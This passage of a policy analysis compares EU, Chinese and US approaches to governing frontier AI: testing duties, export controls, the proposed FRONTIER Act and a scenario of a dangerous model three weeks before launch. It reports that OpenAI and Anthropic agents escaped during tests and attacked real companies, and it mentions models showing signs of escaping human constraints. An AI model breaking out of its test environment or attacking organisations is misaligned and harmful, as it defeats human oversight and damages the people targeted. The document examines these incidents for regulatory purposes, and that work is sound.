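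The inquiries became public in October. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, and that the AI Office found them insufficient and then sent binding requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

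The Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that proceedings could begin in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Four months is slow compared with the American order in June, which took effect within hours, but the Commission has at least asked the companies for their account before deciding anything.

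### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The companies' best defence may be that the Act doesn't apply. Article 2(8), in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company puts it on the market or into service. The relevant recital, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, extends the exclusion to testing aimed at a future product. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, and some lawyers told reporters that this puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority.

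People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The text allows at least three arguments for this view.

One argument that Article 55 applies before a model's release is that it expressly covers risks stemming from the model's development. A company could reply that this means only flaws that development leaves in a model it later sells.

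The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the agents' attacks on real companies probably do not count as such testing. The Act defines it as something a company does on purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. Anthropic believed it was running a simulation, so the attacks were an accident.

The Commission's most promising argument is that the exemption covers work on a model before it goes on the market, so a company testing a model it already sold in Europe would find it much harder to rely on. Whether this argument applies depends on which models were involved and when each went on sale.

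Officials also need a connection to Europe, which is presumably why they asked whether the agents had hit any EU-based organisations. The OpenAI breach happened before the Commission gained the power to issue fines on 2 August, so OpenAI's lawyers could question whether the Commission may fine the company for it.

Virkkunen said on 9 October that Europe's existing rules were adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). That position will be hard to maintain if the companies win this argument, because the Commission could then act against a chatbot on sale in Europe but might be unable to act against a more dangerous model that escaped the week before its launch. Also on 9 October, the AI Office's panel of outside scientists held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission.

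### What China tests

China's compulsory checks are older than Europe's. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. Although legally a filing, this works much like a licence, because a company can't properly launch until the regulator accepts it. Officials had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025. An app that just uses an approved model goes through a simpler registration.

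A standard issued in February 2024 says what companies should test. (It became a national standard in November 2025.) It lists 31 risks, which include subversion of state power, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and violations of privacy. The company, or an assessor it hires, draws questions from prepared banks and checks the answers:

| Questions | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
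| General questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90 per cent of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95 per cent |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses no more than 5 per cent |

The last row is there because a model could otherwise pass by refusing to discuss Chinese history or politics at all. The regulator then does its own checks. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials had visited companies' offices to question their models, and that approval could take months.

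These tests would do little to prevent a catastrophe. A model can answer 15 of 300 questions it should refuse and still pass. That failure rate might be tolerable for censorship, but not for a model that could give out working instructions for a pathogen one time in 20. The tests also measure what the model will say with its safeguards on, whereas CAISI often tests models with them off.

Under the 2024 standard, companies should also watch for the larger dangers, such as AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and misuse in making malware or biological and chemical weapons. But the standard includes no test or pass mark for any of these. Z.ai's chatbot was among the first the regulator approved, in 2023, yet the company's GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's hacking tasks.

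Like the AI Act, the Chinese rules cover little of what happens inside the company. They don't apply to an organisation that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a lab could use a dangerous model internally for months without filing anything.

### China's own export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. China had used export law on AI at least once before, in August 2020, when it restricted exports of recommendation algorithms. That gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok's American business.

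Under the draft rules described in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, for instance on a customer's servers in Singapore, but could let foreigners use the same model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft's main exemptions therefore cover online access, which the US Commerce Department tried to control in June.

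The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, so Airbnb could keep using the Qwen models it has downloaded. The draft is less clear about new releases. It offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that a developer might sometimes need a licence before publishing the weights of a restricted model. If the final version works that way, export law would give China a power over open-weight releases that American officials lack.

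The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. The controls could equally help China keep its best technology at home, or give it something to bargain with, as its limits on rare earths did. ChinaTalk reports in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* that, until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, so the proposal already has some force.

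China may also pass new domestic laws. Its economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering an AI system's whole life cycle, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). If those standards cover development, they could apply to the internal models that the filing rules do not cover. That month an essay from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. These statements are hard to reconcile with President Trump's claim that China will do nothing to hinder AI. However, China has announced plans for faster legislation before without passing a general AI law.

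### How far the comparison goes

| | European Union | China | United States (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers testing | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Offering a service to the Chinese public | The developer's agreement |
| Main concern | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Banned or harmful content | Hacking and other national-security risks |
| Who tests | The developer, with outsiders under the code; the Commission if it chooses | The company or its assessor, then the regulator | CAISI and the security agencies |
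| Can officials stop a model? | Yes, if the provider breaks the Act or the model poses a serious risk | Yes, by not accepting the filing | Not through the testing scheme, but Commerce has used an export order |
| Export controls on models | None aimed at models | Draft of October 2026 | No general rule; letters to single companies |

The European Union shows that a government can require evaluations, and give itself the power to withdraw a model, without first treating AI as a contest with a rival state. China shows that testing and export rules can coexist, since it had compulsory checks on public services three years before it proposed this wider set of export controls. Both differ from the American arrangement, in which the executive can cut off a model's foreign users but no federal law requires a safety test.

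Europe had reasons to take this path that don't apply to the United States. Member states are mainly responsible for national security, while the EU's strongest powers are over what companies sell in its single market, so a product-safety law was the natural tool. The EU's shared export control list covers some advanced chips, but national governments issue the licences. Europe also has few frontier developers, the best known being Mistral in France, so most of the cost of strict rules falls on American companies, and Europe has few leading models whose export it could restrict.

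China's system would be even harder to copy. Its internet regulator and six other agencies issued measures creating a nationwide filing requirement without waiting for the legislature, and companies have little prospect of overturning a refusal in court. An American law that made chatbots pass a test on political opinions would almost certainly violate the First Amendment. Chinese officials also have to review hundreds of services, which favours a standard set of questions and a pass mark, whereas American testers would have about five frontier labs to cover and could spend weeks on each model.

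## Which institutions does each route tend to build?

The disclosure-and-testing route tends to build institutions that check models, such as published standards, a technical evaluator, auditors, an office for incident reports and some way to appeal. The export-control route tends to build institutions in which licensing officers and intelligence analysts check customers, mostly in private and one case at a time, using lists of restricted countries and companies. This is the American pattern, at least, and it has enough exceptions to suggest that the route matters less than the statute officials rely on and the people they are worried about.

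### The six questions, answered

| Question | Disclosure-and-testing route | Export-control route |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The developer at first, then a technical agency or licensed assessor; a senior official in an emergency | BIS, which consults other departments on licences but can send letters on its own |
| On what legal basis? | State laws and federal bills written for AI; voluntary agreements in the meantime | A 2018 statute written for goods and technology of every kind |
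| What triggers action? | Training compute, a new release, a test result or an incident | The item, its destination, or the nationality or headquarters of the user |
| What evidence does it need? | Test results and company records | Chip specifications, customers' identities and intelligence reports |
| What is the remedy? | Publication, fines and repairs; suspension in some bills | A refused or conditional licence |
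| Who can review the decision? | A court, sometimes after a hearing | A court, but mainly on whether officials broke the Constitution or exceeded their powers |

The left-hand column is partly a forecast, because mandatory federal testing and the power to suspend a model exist only in bills. The right-hand column describes law already in force, although lawyers disagree about whether that law covers online access to a model.

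Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes and identified four things a regime needs: an institution with authority and expertise, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. Companies complied less where one was weak. By that standard, both American routes are incomplete. The state disclosure laws have requirements, and Illinois will add verification, but a $1 million fine is weak enforcement against companies this large. The Commerce Department had plenty of power to enforce its June order against Anthropic, but it had no published requirement the company could have met in advance, and it relied on CAISI for the technical assessment.

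Review probably matters most, because any of these institutions will sometimes misjudge a model. If an auditor wrongly reports that a company skipped a test, the company can produce the test record, but a company that receives an export letter may not know what it has to rebut. Rasser quotes Anthropic's complaint that the June letter "did not provide specific details" of the government's concern.

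### Why the institutions differ

The institutions officials build depend on the legal powers they have. Compulsory testing needs a new statute, and legislators demand thresholds, deadlines, hearings and appeals in return for their votes. Under the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on testing, officials would have to publish draft regulations and take comments before finishing them. BIS can issue export rules without a new vote in Congress, which has exempted those rules from that procedure. These differences have little to do with AI, and a testing programme run under export law would probably be as hard to challenge as export controls are.

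The two routes also depend on different kinds of information. To find out whether a model's safeguards work, testers need the model and the developer's records, and it helps if outsiders can repeat the test and catch mistakes. Officials may need informants or intercepted messages to find out whether a buyer in Dubai is a front for a Chinese military laboratory, and they would lose those sources by publishing what they learned. Tests of a model's hacking ability fall in between, because publishing the questions could help an attacker. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified American benchmark with the European Union's public criteria. Europe can easily publish its main criterion, a compute threshold, because it doesn't help hackers.

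The institutions also depend on who is seen as the threat. Concern that anyone might misuse a model leads naturally to safeguards that apply to everyone, whereas concern about China leads to restrictions based on nationality and ownership, which officials can enforce only with nationality checks and records of who owns which company. BIS's November rule on remote computing depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster. Under that test, a large data centre might need a licence to run weather forecasts for a Chinese-owned company, but not to train a dangerous model for a Canadian one.

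Once an agency exists, its staff and the people who deal with it have reasons to keep it going. BIS has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, S&P Global reports, while the administration wants $28 million for CAISI. The comparison is rough because BIS polices many kinds of exports. Independent verification organisations (IVOs) already have an advocate in Fathom, the non-profit that developed the IVO model. Fathom takes no donations from AI developers or other corporations, but it would presumably rather see IVOs do the testing than a much bigger CAISI.

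Three days after signing the June testing order, President Trump told the security agencies in a memorandum to work with industry to make the best models widely available to national-security staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some of the agencies that assess frontier models are therefore also customers for them. An agency that plans to use a model might test it more carefully, but it might also be reluctant to delay it.

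Still, staff and money do not guarantee that an agency will use its powers, or keep them. As of July, BIS had added nobody to its Entity List of restricted companies since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. State agencies may lose some of their powers. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers where those duties concern catastrophic risk. A summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets. New York's new office could lose much of its work soon after opening.

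*Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but gather information, hire experts and prepare flexible powers, because these preparations take years and may be needed suddenly. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost. The approach seems sensible, but it leaves lawmakers less free than it sounds, because the experts' proposals are likely to depend on where they work. Congress will probably get proposals for access controls and classified tests if it puts most of the experts in BIS and the NSA, and proposals for evaluation standards if it puts them in CAISI.

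### Three weeks before launch

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on 22 March. On 1 March its testers find that the model can break into a power company's control systems with little human help, and that its safeguards often fail to stop it.

In the first case, the FRONTIER Act is law and the developer is large enough to need an IVO. The bill's 72-hour reporting duty probably wouldn't cover this finding, because it applies to events such as stolen weights or a loss of control, and nothing has gone wrong yet. The company's staff know about the finding, and its safety framework should set out how they decide what to do. The IVO can see the results if it asks for them, but the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives doesn't expressly require the company to volunteer them.

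If the IVO hears at once and concludes that the company's safeguards are no longer adequate, the deadlines could fall like this:

- **8 March.** The IVO sends a report to the company and to the Under Secretary for AI Security.
- **15 March.** The company tells the IVO what it will fix.
- **22 March.** The IVO gives its opinion on whether the fixes are enough. This is also launch day.
- **29 March.** The company sends its response and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary.

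The ordinary process could therefore finish a week after the launch. Sexton criticises the bill because it never requires anyone to decide, before a release, whether to block the model. In this case the company could launch on time unless someone intervened.

The Commerce Secretary could stop a launch with an emergency order, whether or not the IVO had warned of a danger. The order could also be narrower, covering only some users or uses, or applying only until the company had installed particular safeguards. Power companies and security teams, including foreign ones, could then use the model to find their own weaknesses before the public got access.

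The order would have to include the conditions for lifting it. The company could seek a hearing and, later, court review. It could also apply to have the order lifted and get an answer within 14 days. Customers could not request the hearing. State attorneys general who opted in would receive the IVO's reports and could sue the company for breaking its reporting duties, but the bill gives them no power to suspend a model.

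Under export law, the company would have no general duty to tell BIS what its testers had found. BIS might hear from CAISI, an intelligence agency or a competitor. Rasser recounts that in June, Amazon's chief executive reportedly took a finding by his researchers to the Treasury Secretary, whose department runs neither CAISI nor BIS. Commerce could then, within hours and without formal approval from any other department, send a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner used the model.

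The letter would not directly require the developer to repair its safeguards or postpone its American launch, though officials could ask for both in return for a licence. Americans would keep access if the developer could verify nationality. A power company in Toronto that wanted to test its own defences would need the developer to obtain a licence. The developer could complain to Commerce but would have no right to a hearing on the letter, and its customers would have even less standing.

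Export law can be much faster than the FRONTIER Act's ordinary process. It would lose most of that advantage if the bill passed, because the bill would let the Secretary issue a provisional order just as quickly.

As things stood in early December 2026, the company would probably take the finding to the government under the voluntary testing scheme. The NSA would decide whether the scheme covered the model, and trusted partners might get the model early. With only 21 days left, the company could not offer the full 30-day review without postponing its launch. The order printed in the Federal Register also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which could help distribute fixes for any flaws the model had found. If the company launched against officials' advice, the government would have few ways to stop it except an export letter.

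### If the model never leaves the company

If the developer instead keeps the model for its own research, the FRONTIER Act's assessments and emergency powers would still apply, so officials could legally restrict the model. But they might not hear about it until the company's next periodic summary of internal risks, when it could already have been in use for weeks.

Export law gives officials fewer options, because there are no customers to sort. The Harvard Law Review essay questions whether using a model is an export, but accepts that giving someone direct access to the weights probably counts as releasing technology. BIS might therefore require a licence for foreign researchers who handle the weights. This could reduce the risk of theft by a foreign employee. It would do little to stop the model from escaping, since the remaining staff could keep running it, with fewer colleagues to notice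 if something went wrong.

### Awkward cases

The voluntary testing order is the hardest to fit into the pattern because it belongs to the testing route but relies on a classified benchmark, an intelligence chief and an unpublished framework. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) noted in August that the White House had not said when companies would begin using the framework. A month later, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies and allegations that the framework could hide corruption.

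The order has no testing statute behind it and treats hacking as a matter of national security, which may explain why it resembles an export programme. The Congressional Research Service compares the order's treatment of advanced models to controls on sensors, lasers and aircraft electronics, which have both civilian and military uses. The resemblance could last. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) warns that standards developed through voluntary schemes may later become requirements in regulation or government contracts. If Congress makes testing compulsory, it will already have the NSA's secret benchmark to adopt.

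CAISI and BIS are also both part of the Commerce Department. Sexton counts this in favour of giving CAISI power over releases, because that power would fit well with BIS's control of chip exports. But the Commerce Secretary oversees both, and a Secretary who disliked the result of a CAISI test could still use BIS's powers, because an export letter does not require a failed test.

The FRONTIER Act would give the same Secretary an emergency power, and some of its details resemble export law. An order could apply to "categories of persons", which might allow the Secretary to exclude foreigners. The bill would exempt IVO reports from freedom-of-information requests, though developers would have to publish redacted versions. The Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so a suspension as short as June's could begin and end without a published order.

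Even so, the bill has checks that the June letter lacked. Congress would get a copy of any order within three days, and the Secretary would have to publish the reasons for withdrawing an order early, with redactions allowed for trade secrets and national security.

The export side has exceptions too. BIS publishes its chip rules with exact numbers, so a manufacturer can work out whether a product needs a licence. Secrecy and improvisation are mainly found in the letters to single companies. At the July hearing that S&P Global covered, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through such letters instead of writing rules that apply to everyone.

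Many people, including Amodei, support both routes. The two are consistent because testing addresses the safety of American models, while chip controls address China's access to chips. The country may therefore end up with both sets of institutions, and someone will have to decide which prevails when they disagree about a model, as Commerce and its own testers may have done in June.

### Designs that join the two

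The government could make testing a condition of an export licence. It already requires an American laboratory to test certain chips bound for China to confirm their performance. For models, BIS could require a licence to serve foreign users, then grant one automatically to any developer whose model had passed a published CAISI evaluation. The June order doesn't clearly prevent this, because it states only that nothing "in this section" authorises compulsory licensing, which leaves other laws as they were. Most leading developers have foreign customers, so most would probably accept the test.

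Making testing a condition of an export licence would be a quick way to get models tested, but probably a bad one. The Commerce Department would first have to establish that using a model counts as an export. A developer with no foreign users or staff could skip the evaluation, and so could most open-weight developers, because export regulations generally do not apply to published technology. Officials might also withhold a licence during a trade dispute, even if the model had passed. If Congress wants developers to test their models, it would do better to require that directly.

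Rasser proposes a new agency to review the security of frontier models, with emergency powers written for the purpose, proper funding and safeguards against capture. He expects critics to say that the industry or the president would end up controlling it. He replies that the present system is already open to capture, because officials without a proper procedure may act on one company's unverified claims about another. This is a strong argument for having a procedure, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about presidential control, since a new agency would probably answer to the White House, as most others do.

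A more modest plan from the Federation of American Scientists would keep the classified process but add outside assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have security clearances, work for the agencies involved and don't depend on AI developers for money. NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

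The plan should catch some technical mistakes, and it would be fairly easy to start because the contracts and secure buildings already exist. But the Defense Department would choose the assessors and already gives them much of their work, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the government. Published criteria might help foreign defenders if a German power company could qualify on the same terms as an American one.

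The FRONTIER Act would try to keep the routes separate by making its emergency procedure the only way to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk. If officials used another power, the restriction would be unenforceable and the developer could sue, an option that export law doesn't now provide. The rule applies when that risk is the reason "in whole or in substantial part". If an export order cited both hacking and foreign intelligence services, as a repeat of the June order might, a judge might have to decide how much of the reasoning was about catastrophic risk.

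Shared standards among allies would help the foreign users whom an American order cuts off. Rasser wants his agency to work towards mutual recognition, in which allied governments accept one another's reviews. If Britain's AI Security Institute had tested a model to a common standard, Washington might let British hospitals and banks keep using it while officials looked into a new problem. Winter and Bullock also want secure channels for allies to share information about models' abilities and risks.

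The secrecy of the American framework is an obstacle for allies. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, and the public can't tell. If it does, allies could not test the models that matter most. They also can't compare their own hacking tests with a secret benchmark, although close intelligence partners such as Britain might get access to it.

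Allied governments already coordinate some export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that agree on lists of sensitive goods and technology. Each government still issues its own licences. The group decides by consensus, so Russia, which is a member, could block a common list for AI models, and allies that wanted one would probably have to draw it up somewhere else. They would also have to agree on what the tests should cover. The EU's rules include loss of control and large-scale manipulation, while the classified American benchmark measures only hacking, so a European regulator would still have to do much of the testing on a model that had passed the American benchmark.
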